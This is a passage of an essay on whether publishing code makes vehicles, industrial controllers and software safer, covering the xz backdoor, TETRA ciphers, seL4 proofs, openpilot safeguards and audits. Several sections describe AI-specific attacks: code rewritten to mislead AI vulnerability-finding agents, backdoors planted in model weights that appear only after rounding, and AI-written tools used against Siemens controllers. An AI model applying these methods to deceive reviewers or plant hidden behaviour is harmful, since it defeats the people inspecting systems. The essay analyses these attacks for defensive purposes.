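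In late 2023, ETSI (2023) announced that it would publish all of its TETRA ciphers, including three introduced in 2022. It accepted that public scrutiny lets people find flaws before a cipher is widely used. Researchers could then examine TEA7, the new cipher for industry. It takes a 192-bit key but provides only 56 bits of security, according to *TETRA Algorithm set B* (2024), the summary of a talk at the German hacker congress 38C3. ETSI's *Additional security measures introduced in TETRA standards* (2026) states that TEA1, TEA4 and TEA7 have reduced keys to satisfy export controls. Openness has therefore largely solved the integrity problem, because buyers can find out what they are getting, but it has not made the weak ciphers stronger.

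Publication has also given users of TEA3 some reassurance from outside researchers, in addition to ETSI's own. *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* reports that part of the cipher splits into two smaller halves, which at first looked like a deliberate weakness, but the researchers could not turn this into a practical attack.

In 2023 Midnight Blue advised users of TEA1 to add end-to-end encryption, which protects a message from sender to receiver. It later examined one such scheme, also secret, and found a version that reduces a 128-bit key to 56 bits, as The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reports. ETSI replied that the scheme is not part of its standard. Midnight Blue also found that ETSI's fix for one of the original flaws did not work, and that another flaw, which lets an attacker extract keys, cannot be repaired in one maker's radios because of their design.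 Owners could not simply install a patch for these problems, even after inspectors had found them.

### Data from a Tesla's Autopilot computer

Anyone who gets hold of a radio or a car can try to extract its secrets. In December 2023, three researchers from the Technical University of Berlin described how they had broken into the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot by briefly disturbing its power supply at the right moment, which made it skip a security check. According to press reports, the equipment cost about 600 euros.

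This gave them full control of the computer and let them copy its software and data. They recovered a video that a previous owner had deleted, along with the location where the car had recorded it. They also found a hidden setting, nicknamed "Elon mode", that lets the car drive without asking the driver to touch the steering wheel. Another Tesla enthusiast had noticed this setting earlier that year.

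The researchers needed physical access to the computer, so the attack did not let them control other people's cars. But one extraction can reveal software that every car of that model shares. Tesla's secrecy therefore delayed both honest inspectors and attackers but did not stop them.

Publishing the software would have revealed the hidden driving mode to owners without anyone having to break into a car. It would not have justified exposing the deleted video. A maker can publish its code and still protect the personal data and keys on each device.

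### The backdoor in xz

The backdoor in xz was hidden in an open project, unlike the earlier cases, in which closed code hid something from outsiders. xz is a set of compression tools that many versions of Linux include, and for years one volunteer did most of the work on it. An account named Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in 2021. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer to accept help. Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to publish new releases.

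In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the remote login program loads part of xz, and the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on those machines. It checked for a digital signature, much like the first construction that Goldwasser and colleagues describe for neural networks, so an outsider sending ordinary test inputs would almost certainly never have triggered it.

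Part of the XZ Utils attack was in the public repository, disguised as damaged compression test files. The instructions that activated it were only in the packaged source code that Jia Tan prepared for distributors, so even someone who read the repository carefully would have missed them. Reproducible builds could help, but only if they start from the repository and not from the altered package.

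Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the xz project, discovered the backdoor while testing a database. He noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and using a surprising amount of processing power. He traced the delay to xz, compared the package with the repository, and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first bad release. By then the backdoor had reached several test versions of Linux, but hardly any of the stable versions that most organisations use.

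Openness gave the attackers a way in, because a stranger using a false name could earn the right to publish code. It also let Freund investigate without asking anyone for permission. With a closed program, Freund could have reported the slow logins but would have found it much harder to explain them. A company that keeps its code closed knows who its employees are, which should make this kind of attack harder. But outsiders have also tampered with closed software. In 2020, attackers slipped malicious code into updates from the American company SolarWinds, and the security company FireEye discovered it about nine months later.

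Comparing five weeks with nine months doesn't establish that open projects catch backdoors faster. Freund found the backdoor because it caused a noticeable delay, which a more careful attacker might have avoided. Nobody knows how many backdoors remain undetected in open or closed software.

The xz backdoor would not have affected most cars or drones, because it targeted the type of processor found in servers and desktop computers. A similar attack on a small library for embedded devices could reach machines whose owners seldom update them. Updating late might spare these owners a backdoor that someone finds within weeks, but one they had already installed could stay on their machines for months.

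### An open library in attacks on Siemens controllers

Attackers can benefit from open code without tampering with it. In August 2026, five US agencies warned of a campaign against Siemens S7 controllers, which operate equipment in factories, power stations and waterworks (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, advisory AA26-231A, 2026).

Attackers used AI to write programs based on snap7, an open-source library for communicating with Siemens S7 controllers. Engineers use the library for ordinary monitoring, and the attackers disguised their programs as monitoring tools. The programs could read and change a controller's memory, settings and the logic that runs the equipment. U.S. agencies believe the attackers were mainly studying their targets and preparing to cause disruption later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens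 S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also distinguishes this activity from confirmed destructive attacks.

The attackers used internet scanning services to find controllers that anyone could reach online, and looked for outdated software with known vulnerabilities or for default and weak login settings. The campaign did not rely on new flaws, so the agencies mainly recommend taking controllers off the public internet, installing existing patches and strengthening access controls.

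Without snap7, the attackers would have had to find or write other code that used the controllers' protocol. That extra work might have delayed less capable attackers, since unfamiliar protocols stopped some AI agents in the PLCBench experiments. Withdrawing the library now would achieve little, because anyone can keep a copy, and it would inconvenience the engineers who rely on it. The library can also help defenders detect an attack, and the agencies advise plants to watch for it on computers that have no approved reason to use it.

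The advisory shows that attackers have combined AI with open industrial software outside a laboratory, but it doesn't say how many controllers they reached or how many similar attempts failed. It is poor evidence for closing the controllers' code, which was already closed. A controller with a default password and a direct internet connection would be vulnerable whether its code was open or closed.

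### Cal.com and Discourse

In April 2026 Cal.com cited AI as its reason for closing the code of its appointment-scheduling software, which it had developed in public for five years. Its co-founder and chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, explains the decision in a blog post (Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*).

Pumfleet argues that publishing code used to be safer because few people had the skill and patience to search all of it. AI can now search a whole codebase systematically, and Pumfleet compares publishing code to handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault". For example, an AI model found a flaw that had remained in the public code of a security-focused version of the BSD operating system for 27 years, and it produced working exploits within hours.

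Cal.com could scan its own code, but Pumfleet says different AI tools report different flaws. A company that has fixed every flaw its own tools found therefore can't assume that an attacker's tools will find none. Pumfleet admits that closing the code is not a perfect solution but thinks it reduces the risk to customers' data. Cal.com still publishes a version for hobbyists, called Cal.diy, though it has rewritten important parts of its commercial product, including the login system.

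Discourse, which makes software for online forums, replied that it would keep its code open. It agrees that AI has made attacks faster and says its own staff have used AI to find many flaws. But it argues that attackers do not need the source, since AI can examine binaries and probe a running service. Much of a web application also runs in the user's browser, where anyone can inspect it. On this view, closing the code hides only part of the system from attackers and prevents outside researchers and contributors from helping to defend it.

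Discourse supports this with its own practice. It has AI models examine the software piece by piece, and an agent must then demonstrate each suspected flaw on a working copy before a person reviews it. The latest monthly release fixed 50 security problems found this way. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at normal prices, but around $50 with subsidised subscriptions. Discourse says it can deploy fixes to every site it hosts within hours. More than 22,000 communities use the software, and after 13 years the company has seen no evidence that publishing the code made it less secure.

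That record is limited evidence, because Discourse can't compare it with 13 years of closed development. Most of those years also came before AI could search code this well. Discourse says its bug bounty programme works better with public code, but it has paused cash rewards because AI has made flaws so easy to find that it is hard to pay for them fairly.

Discourse also suspects that firms close their code for business reasons, such as keeping it from competitors, and present the decision as a security measure. The Pragmatic Engineer asks whether Cal.com would have closed its code without AI. Pumfleet's argument could still be right if Cal.com had a business motive, but the company's decision would then be weaker evidence that the danger is serious.

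Scanning and repairing first removes most of the flaws attackers could use if their tools find mostly the same ones as the company's, but leaves many if they find different ones. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic found many duplicates among its models' reports, which suggests considerable overlap. But in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the same agent found mostly different flaws with the source code than without it.

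### The same choice for a car or a power plant

Closing the code protects a machine less than it protects an online service. Cal.com can keep its server software on its own computers, so attackers get neither the source nor the binary, but a carmaker sells the binary with every car. Discourse's claim that AI doesn't need the source therefore applies better to cars than to the websites Discourse was defending.

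Discourse's other main defence, rapid repair, is much harder to apply to machines, since industrial devices often wait months for a patch. In *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, an introduction to a public conversation with Cal.com's chief executive, apenwarr (2026) suggests that reviewing AI-written fixes may become the next bottleneck in open-source software. In a power plant, a fix that people had reviewed in an hour would still have to wait to be installed.

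The invented rates from the earlier patch-window example can show when closing the code would help. Suppose defenders have just found a flaw, and attackers without the source would find it on their own at a rate of 0.01 per day. Access to the source might make attackers four times faster, as in that example, or only 1.3 times faster, which is closer to the cost difference in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. The table gives the chance that attackers find the flaw before owners install the fix.

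| Time until the fix is installed | Closed code | Open code, attackers 1.3 times faster | Open code, attackers four times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% |
| 30 days | 26% | 32% | 70% |
| 6 months | 84% | 91% | Over 99% |

Secrecy helps most when repairs take weeks, and only if attackers struggle to read the binary. A car fleet with slow wireless updates could be in that position. Publishing the code adds little danger after a flaw's discovery if a website installs fixes within hours, so Discourse can reasonably stay open. Secrecy also does little for a plant that takes six months to install fixes, because attackers have plenty of time with or without the source code. Like the earlier calculation, the table omits the benefit of outside readers who find flaws before attackers do.

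The maker of a machine can still copy part of Discourse's method by scanning the code before the first unit goes on sale, when no owner has to wait for a fix. Testing each suspected flaw would require a good simulator or spare hardware, whereas Discourse needs only a copy of its website. Pumfleet warns that different AI tools find different flaws, so the maker could repeat the scan with several. After the sale, the maker would have to rely more on protections that work without an immediate update, such as isolating controllers from the internet or limiting how hard a car can steer.

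Neither company discusses the possibility that a maker cheats. A user of scheduling software mainly wants it to keep data safe, but a car owner may also want to know whether the car runs differently during an inspection. If a carmaker followed Cal.com's example and published a hobbyist edition while rewriting the version in its cars, researchers could study the public code without learning whether the cars had code to detect tests.

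## Tests of technical safeguards that work when the code is public

A carmaker that publishes the code its cars run needs protections that still hold after attackers have read it. The most direct test is to give skilled attackers the code and let them try to defeat the protections. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did this with a drone and a helicopter in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme.

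### A helicopter whose attackers had the source

Cofer, Gacek and colleagues rebuilt the software of a hobby quadcopter and most of the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a ten-metre helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot (*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, 2018). A red team (professional testers who play the attacker) received the design documents, source code, binaries and analysis results.

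The original aircraft were easy to attack. The quadcopter's radio link had no encryption, and the red team broke into the helicopter's software within an hour through faulty settings and memory flaws in third-party components. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes one way the attackers took over the drone. They entered through the camera software, found the encryption keys and replaced them, then took control with their own ground station.

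The engineers began the rebuild with a precise model of each aircraft's software, listing its components and the messages that each could send. They used automated tools to check the model against rules, such as one that the aircraft accepts commands from a ground station only within that station's level of authority. They then rewrote critical components in a language that rules out common memory errors. They installed seL4, a microkernel, on the computer that handles the radio and the camera. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory each program may use and which other programs it may contact.

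The camera software ran as an untrusted guest on top of seL4. If an attacker took over that software and tried to overwrite the encryption keys, the kernel would block the write because the software has no permission to use the memory that holds them. The proof covers every request the camera software could make.

*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes layered proofs that the kernel's source code does what its specification requires, that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability, and that the binary behaves as the source code does. Because of the last proof, a faulty compiler cannot undermine the result. Anyone can download the kernel and rerun the proofs, so a customer doesn't have to take the developers' word for them.

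The red team attacked the rebuilt helicopter through a doctored maintenance device plugged into its USB socket. In another test, the camera software stood in for a component that a supplier had tampered with, and tried to change the flight route. Both attacks failed. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team had six weeks, and after its first attempts failed, the engineers gave it control of the camera software. It could not get any further, even when the engineers repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board. Aviation Today reports that attackers could still interfere with the drone's camera but could not reach the flight controls or the encryption.

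This is strong evidence about break-ins, because the attackers had the source code and, in the last round, a foothold inside the aircraft. It is weaker evidence about the proofs, because the engineers adopted the proven kernel in the same project in which they separated the components, switched to a safer language and improved the authentication. We can't tell from the test how much each change contributed. The test also took place before AI agents could search code.

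### What lay outside the proof

DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's part of the system. That guarantee depends on the engineers' assumptions, including that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, so an attacker who stole an operator's identity could crash the aircraft. The engineers also could not prevent radio jamming. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system without such a guarantee and relied on the seL4 computer to shield it from the outside world.

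The kernel also has unproven parts, which people have reviewed by hand. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, lists the start-up code, some hand-written machine instructions and the code that manages the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. The notes for version 16.0.0 (seL4, 2026) describe a flaw in the cache code that let a program crash the whole system. In every earlier version, the flaw affected some configurations that the proofs covered. The proofs did not rule it out because they assumed that this code was correct. A program could use the flaw only if it had permissions that seL4's standard toolkits do not normally give to components.

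The next release followed an audit of code outside the proofs. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems. Other verified software has failed in the same way. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer tested a verified compression library with many random inputs and found a memory flaw in the software that runs beneath it. A November 2026 review of AI and software flaws, which shares the short title *SoK* with the review of sensor attacks cited earlier, concludes that verified systems have failed mostly where they meet unverified code. Attackers can use a published proof to decide which parts to skip, but defenders can also use it to decide which parts to work on.

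Proof also takes a lot of work. The first proof of seL4's correctness took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would need about 1,100 person-years unless engineers could divide it into independent parts. AI may reduce this work, but *SoK* cites a benchmark in which models were weak at writing code, specification and proof together.

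None of this work proves that a neural network perceives the road correctly. The quadcopter's flight controls did not depend on its camera software, which picked out objects of a chosen colour. In openpilot, the network that processes the camera images also sets the steering. seL4 could stop an attacker who had taken over that network's program from rewriting the panda's limits. But a dirty patch of road could still mislead the network, and seL4 would allow the resulting steering command because it would be a permitted message from a permitted sender. According to Heiser, the Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024. Any driving network in those cars has the same weakness.

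### Brakes with their own sensors

A separate safety system can limit the harm when a neural network makes a mistake. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* tests several such systems on openpilot in a simulator. The car travelled at 50 miles per hour towards slower traffic. One attack made the vehicle ahead seem farther away, another made the car steer along a false curve, and a third combined the two. Without safeguards, all 120 drives under each attack ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane.

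The table gives the percentage of drives in which each safeguard prevented the accident. The simulated driver reacted after 2.5 seconds. The command limits are a copy of the panda's checks.

| Safeguard | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
| Emergency braking that uses the false distance | 19.2 | 40.0 | 25.8 |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
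| Driver and command limits | 45.0 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
| A second neural network that takes over the controls | 32.5 | 40.0 | 23.1 |

Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident in the false-distance attack. Its code can be public, because an attacker who has read it still has to deceive a second sensor. But the braking prevented every accident partly because the simulation gave it the true distance, which a real radar sometimes measures incorrectly.

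Braking helped much less when the car followed a false curve, because brakes can't steer. It prevented some of these accidents only because the car was also speeding towards the vehicle ahead, and braking stopped it before it left its lane. Alert drivers did better here. A driver who reacted within one second prevented 77.5 per cent of these accidents, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40 per cent. One combination of safeguards normally prevented 47 per cent, but only 18 per cent on a simulated icy road.

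Safeguards can also interfere with each other. In the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents. The rate fell to 38 per cent when the researchers added command limits, then rose to 52 per cent when they also added emergency braking. They attribute the lower rate with all three safeguards to the brakes, which had priority over the driver's actions. The rise after the brakes were added makes this doubtful, but the researchers did not test the driver and the brakes without the limits, so the cause remains unclear.

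The second neural network prevented nearly all the collisions with the vehicle ahead in the false-distance attack, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66 per cent of those drives.

These results come from simulation, and the researchers altered the driving network's output directly instead of showing it a patch. They assumed the attacker knew openpilot thoroughly. But they took the size of the errors from earlier attacks that weren't designed to defeat these safeguards, so an attacker who planned around the brakes might do better.

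### Linking the reviewed code to the car

Reviewing public code protects a car's owner only if the car runs that code. Four checks can establish that it does. Suppose a maker publishes version 42 of its braking software.

The first check is a reproducible build. The maker, a university and a motoring club each compile the source with the same compiler and settings. Each then calculates a fingerprint of the binary, a number that in practice changes if anyone alters a single bit. If all three fingerprints match, the maker has not secretly added anything to the binary. All three must compile from the public repository, as the xz attack showed. The comparison would not expose a flaw in the source or a fault in a compiler they all use.

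Next, the maker signs the fingerprint and the version number with its private key. The car checks the signature before it installs the update, so a criminal who takes over the download server can't make the car install an altered version. The signature doesn't protect the car if someone steals the key or an insider misuses it. An old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so the car must reject any version number lower than the installed one.

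A signature checked at installation does not stop someone from rewriting the car's memory later. Secure boot repeats the check every time the car starts. A small program stored permanently in the chip checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the braking software. The first program is a weak point because the maker can't correct a mistake in it. The power-supply attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer got past a check of this kind.

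Secure boot protects the car but gives an outsider no evidence of what software it is running, so an inspector needs attestation. The inspector sends the car a random number. A security chip, which recorded the fingerprint of each program during start-up, signs those fingerprints together with the random number. The inspector checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint 7C1F. The random number prevents the car from replaying an answer from before somebody changed its software.

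As with attested training, the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the chip's key. Attestation also covers only the software the car loaded at start-up. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in the running software can take control of the brakes while the car still reports 7C1F. The inspector must also check every relevant computer, since a maker could publish braking software with no test detector and put one in the engine controller.

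A car that accepts only software signed by its maker also rejects anyone else's repairs to that software. The maker can avoid this by letting owners add their own signing keys, but must then stop thieves and tamperers from adding theirs.

### Faults that leave the software unchanged

An attack on the hardware can change what a machine does without altering its software. In *Glitch in the Sky*, Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the failsafe in the drone autopilot PX4, which commands the drone to return home or land if it loses its radio link or its battery runs low. The researchers briefly lowered the supply voltage of a processor while it ran this code, to see whether this would cause a wrong decision.

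Wrong decisions were common, and the most frequent was to do nothing. In a simulation of one failsafe, 1,363 of 26,976 faults (about 5 per cent) changed the outcome in a way an attacker could use. The public code helped the researchers find the vulnerable moments, although they assume that an attacker would also buy an identical controller to practise on.

Every check in the update chain would have passed, because the software was genuine. The attacker would need physical access, and Hsiao and colleagues imagine someone hiding a small circuit board inside the drone before delivery. They tested a development board running an isolated part of PX4, but did not build the hidden board or attack a complete drone. They then used a flight simulator to simulate what would happen if the failsafe selected no action. The drone hovered instead of returning home when it lost its radio link or its battery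 was low. When the battery was almost empty, it landed anyway, apparently because another part of PX4 took priority, which gave the drone protection that a signature could not.

### Signatures on weights

A maker can fingerprint and sign a file of weights just as it signs a program. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) recommends this for models that developers download from elsewhere. One reason is that a model file can contain hidden commands as well as weights. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face, in a file format that can run such commands when someone opens the file.

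A signature on published weights may not cover the weights in the car. Makers often shrink a model to fit a small processor by rounding its weights. If the converter rounds to the nearest half, 0.24 becomes 0 and 0.26 becomes 0.5, so two weights that were almost equal now differ by 0.5. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which attackers used this effect to plant behaviour that appeared only after the conversion, so an inspector who tested the original would miss it. The maker therefore needs to sign the rounded file too, and publish the conversion program so that others can repeat the conversion and compare fingerprints.

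Even a complete chain shows only that the car has the published weights, though attested training can add evidence about where they came from.

### Code rewritten to confuse AI agents

Few defences have been tested against AI attackers. *SoK* reports that none of the sources behind its comparison of defences included such a test. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AntiAgent, a tool for protecting JavaScript programs. JavaScript is the main programming language of websites and often reaches users as source code. AntiAgent rewrites a program before release so that it works as before but misleads AI agents that search it for flaws.

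One program could become extremely slow when a visitor submitted a long piece of text. AntiAgent added code that made a cleaned copy of the text but never used it, and code that removed certain characters and later put them back. Codex had found the flaw in the original program. In the rewritten version, it concluded that the text was safe and reported nothing, although the flaw could still be exploited.

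The researchers tried the tool on 40 real programs, each with one known flaw that was disclosed after the tested models were released.

| Agent | Flaws found in the original | Flaws found after rewriting | Share of reports that were real, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 45% | 78%, 49% |
| OpenAnt | 87.5% | 35% | 52%, 41% |
| ZCode | 70% | 27.5% | 38%, 32% |
| Codex | 62.5% | 30% | 82%, 59% |

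The rewritten programs passed all 10,062 tests and took 11 per cent longer to run. Protecting a program cost about $2 on average. Searching a protected program cost the agents between 1.2 and 2.7 times as much as searching the original.

Part of the protection depends on secrecy. When the researchers described AntiAgent's tricks to Codex and removed comments and unused code, it found 42.5 per cent of the flaws. This was still well below its original 62.5 per cent, so the method gives some protection even when attackers know how it works. But the study assumes that attackers can't get the original source. A project that develops its code in public would have to hide the readable version, which is closer to closing the code than to protecting open code.

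The protection would also hinder honest reviewers. A reviewer using Claude Code would have found all 40 flaws in the original programs but only 18 in the rewritten ones, with more false alarms to sort through. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the method could hide flaws in malicious software or obstruct legitimate reviews, but they measured only its effect on detection, not whether it would prevent more harm than it causes. They plan to release the tool only to people whose purposes they have reviewed. A carmaker with something to hide could use similar methods, and a reproducible build would then match the car's software to code written to mislead reviewers.

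The study covered web programs, with a small trial in Python, so its results may not carry over to the code in a brake controller. The slowdown could also matter more there. If a controller has 10 milliseconds for a calculation that takes 9.5, an 11 per cent slowdown makes it miss the deadline.

### Repairs that don't wait for a shutdown

Misleading an agent does not fix the flaw. For a plant that stops only once a year, it would be better to repair the controller while it runs, a practice engineers call live patching or hot patching.

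Suppose a controller repeats its calculations every 10 milliseconds and takes 6 milliseconds to do them. A live patch first loads the corrected code into spare memory while the old code keeps running. In one of the 4-millisecond gaps, it changes a single instruction so that the next round of calculations uses the new code, without stopping the heater or pump it controls.

Live patching is simple when the patch only adds a missing check, but harder when the new code stores its data differently. A heater's controller, for example, may keep a running total of how far the temperature has strayed from its target, and a patch that resets or misreads this total could suddenly change the heat output. The operator therefore still has to test the patch on a spare controller and may need approval for it, so live patching removes only the wait for a shutdown.

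Live patching also complicates the checks in the update chain. A controller that accepts changes while running must verify the signature on each one, or attackers can install their own changes the same way. If the security chip recorded fingerprints of the code only at start-up, attestation will describe the old code until the controller restarts. Public source code and a reproducible build make it easier for an outsider to write a live patch for an abandoned product, because they show exactly where each function lies in memory.

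When a repair has to wait, operators can shield the device by blocking the route an attack would take. Makers give them little help with this. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) examines nearly 1,400 flaws that the US government lists as known to have been exploited. It estimates that 65 per cent could occur in industrial plants. The maker's advice included a specific measure operators could use instead of a patch for only 13.4 per cent of all the listed flaws.

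Huff and colleagues then used descriptions of the attacks to work out their own measures for 198 flaws. The most common was to divide the network into zones, so that an office computer, for example, can't contact a pump controller. They rated more than half of the measures highly effective, but they based this on their own judgement and did not test the measures against attackers.

The invented rates from the earlier patch-window examples illustrate what shielding could achieve. With closed code and a six-month wait, attackers found the flaw in time in 84 per cent of cases. If zoning left only a tenth of those attackers able to reach the controller, the chance that one of them found the flaw in time would fall to 17 per cent. With open code and attackers four times faster, the same reduction in attackers would lower the chance from over 99 to 52 per cent. Zoning does not stop an attacker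 who is already in the controller's zone or who paints a false sign in front of a camera.

### Which adversaries each safeguard stops

The table compares how well the five safeguards resist the four types of adversary introduced at the start. Its entries combine test results with reasoning about how each safeguard works, because no experiment has tested all five against all four adversaries.

| Safeguard | Outside attacker | Supply-chain tamperer | Malicious insider | Dishonest maker |
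|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven isolation | Contains a break-in, but not a misled network | Contains a tampered component | Contains changes to untrusted components | Lets customers check the proven rules |
| Independent brakes and limits | Prevent many collisions and fewer lane departures | Help if the tamperer has not altered them | Help if the insider has not altered them | Little help, since the maker designs them |
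| Build, signature, secure boot and attestation | Block altered software, but not attacks on genuine software | Block or expose most substitutions | Expose changes outside the public source | Expose unpublished code, if someone else certifies the security chip |
| Rewriting code against AI | Slows the search for flaws | Little help | Can hide the insider's change | Can hide the deception |
| Live patching and shielding | Shorten the exposure or block network attacks | Remove tampering sooner once someone finds it | Remove the change sooner once someone finds it | No help |

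Of the safeguards here, only independent brakes and limits offer any protection when an outsider feeds the driving network misleading camera images. But they are the least reliable at keeping the car in its lane, where openpilot's own limits gave incomplete protection.

The update chain is the most useful of these safeguards against a dishonest maker, but only some of its parts help. The maker holds the signing key, so the signature check and secure boot will accept whatever it installs. A reproducible build and attestation can reveal a difference between the published code and the car's code, but only if the maker doesn't also control the security chip's key. A maker with that key can sign the published code's fingerprint, 7C1F, for a car that runs something else.

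## Arrangements that let some people inspect code and not others

A maker can show its code to some people without publishing it. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, note that people can exploit what a designer discloses, and advise designers to consider who a system should be transparent to, and about what. A regulator might need to read a car's braking code, while the owner might only need evidence that the car runs the version the regulator read.

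| Arrangement | Who sees the secrets | What they see | When | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential audit | Reviewers who have agreed to secrecy | Code, weights or data, as agreed | Before sale or after an accident | The reviewers' conclusions, if released |
| Escrow | Whoever the contract names | A deposited copy of the source | After an agreed event, such as the maker's bankruptcy | Usually nothing |
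| Staged release | Selected groups | The system or part of it | Weeks or months before everyone else | The same material later, if the maker keeps its promise |
| Open design, attack details withheld | Trusted defenders | Working attacks and the settings of defences | As people find them | The design, test methods and known hazards |
| Audit in protected hardware | Neither side sees the other's | Only the agreed test result | Whenever both sides agree | The result, with signed evidence of what ran |

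### What each arrangement reveals

In a confidential audit, reviewers examine the code under a secrecy agreement, as Michael Barr's team did with Toyota's throttle software. If they also get the weights, they can run white-box tests on the neural network. Attackers learn nothing from the audit unless a reviewer leaks the material or someone breaks into the reviewers' computers.

Escrow mainly protects customers whose supplier disappears. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which gives it to the customer if an agreed event occurs. A power plant could then pay someone else to repair an abandoned controller. If the deposit includes every release and its build instructions, investigators could also use it after a car crash to rebuild the software the car was running. The escrow company should try building the software when the deposit arrives, because otherwise a customer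 may discover years later that part of it is missing.

Staged release gives chosen defenders a head start. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding software flaws. According to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, selected companies and vetted researchers could use it to scan important software before attackers had similar tools. A carmaker could give a new driving network to several universities three months before publishing the weights, and retrain it if the universities found a way to make it steer a car off the road. However, defenders outside the chosen group have to wait, and attackers may find another tool in the meantime.

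*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing a system's design but withholding precise instructions for attacking it. Each version of an AI system would have a public, machine-readable "system card" listing the system's components, the origin of its data, its known hazards and the fixes so far. Each hazard would have a number, like those in the CVE list. Only trusted people would receive the prompts that testers used to defeat a safeguard and the thresholds at which a filter acts. A driving network's card might warn that dirt on the road can shift the lane it detects, without including a pattern that does so.

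Sidhpurwala and colleagues base the proposal on an analogy with open-source software, where they argue that openness led to faster repairs. They illustrate the proposal with an imaginary health chatbot and do not test it against attackers. The proposal also relies heavily on the maker's honesty, because the maker decides how much to disclose and would number its own hazards until a central body exists. A carmaker with a hidden test detector could therefore leave the detector off the card.

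### Testing a secret model with secret questions

A regulator and a carmaker can run a test without showing each other their secrets. Suppose the regulator has 10,000 private driving scenes and the carmaker has a private neural network. They agree on a short test program that both can read. A processor loads the program into a protected area and signs a report of the program's fingerprint. Once both sides have checked the report, the regulator sends the scenes and the carmaker sends the network's weights, encrypted so that only this program can open them. The program runs the network on every scene, reports that the car left its lane in 37 of them, and erases everything else.

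The result reveals very little about the network, because a count between 0 and 10,000 carries at most about 13 bits of information, far too little to reconstruct hundreds of millions of weights. Much more would leak if the program reported the steering command for every scene or if the regulator could repeat the test without limit. Keeping the scenes secret also makes it harder to cheat as Volkswagen did.

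The carmaker could still submit a better network than the one in its cars. To prevent this, the program should also report the fingerprint of the weights, which the regulator can compare with attestation from cars bought at ordinary dealers. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, as they do with attested training.

A test of this kind finds only what its program is written to detect. The regulator could run a tool like CurveDiff in the protected area to search the engine software for a known type of test detector. A human reader might notice something suspicious that nobody had thought to search for, but no human reads the code in this arrangement.

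### Trusting the auditor

The usual objection to all these arrangements is that people who cannot inspect the code must trust those who can. The maker may have chosen the auditors and be paying them. It can also mislead them, as Barr said Toyota had misled NASA about its computer's memory. A government auditor may prefer to keep a flaw secret and exploit it. When code is public, an outsider like Andres Freund, who found the xz backdoor, can investigate without anyone's permission.

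Defenders of audits can reply that people who are allowed to inspect code may not do so. TETRA's protocol was public for more than 20 years before anyone reported its flaws, whereas Barr's team was paid to study Toyota's code. Most car owners couldn't judge the code themselves, so they would rely on experts even if it were open. An audit deserves more trust if the public can see who paid for it, what the auditors were allowed to examine, and the fingerprint of the software they approved.

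Britain's examination of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei shows that a confidential audit can give the public reason to doubt a product without releasing its code. From 2010, a centre that Huawei paid for studied the source code of equipment used in British telephone networks, and an oversight board led by a senior British security official published annual reports. In 2018 and 2019 the board warned that the centre could not be sure the code it had read was the code running in the networks, because Huawei's build process did not allow a reliable comparison. A private audit therefore needs a reproducible build as much as a public one does.

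These replies answer only part of the objection. Outsiders can check a fingerprint, but without seeing the code they cannot check the auditors' judgement of it. Several auditors with different interests would help, though not if they all relied on the same false statement from the maker.

### When EU authorities may demand source code

Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives the national authorities that police products on the market full access to a "high-risk" AI system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. To see the source code, they must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. They must need the code to assess whether the system meets the act's requirements, and they must have exhausted tests and audits based on the maker's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. They must keep what they learn confidential.

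comma.ai does roughly the reverse with openpilot, publishing the code and weights but keeping most of the data. The article doesn't mention weights by name, so a maker might dispute whether a request for data or source code covers them. The conditions also favour a maker that writes misleading documentation, because the authority has to work through it before it can ask for the code.

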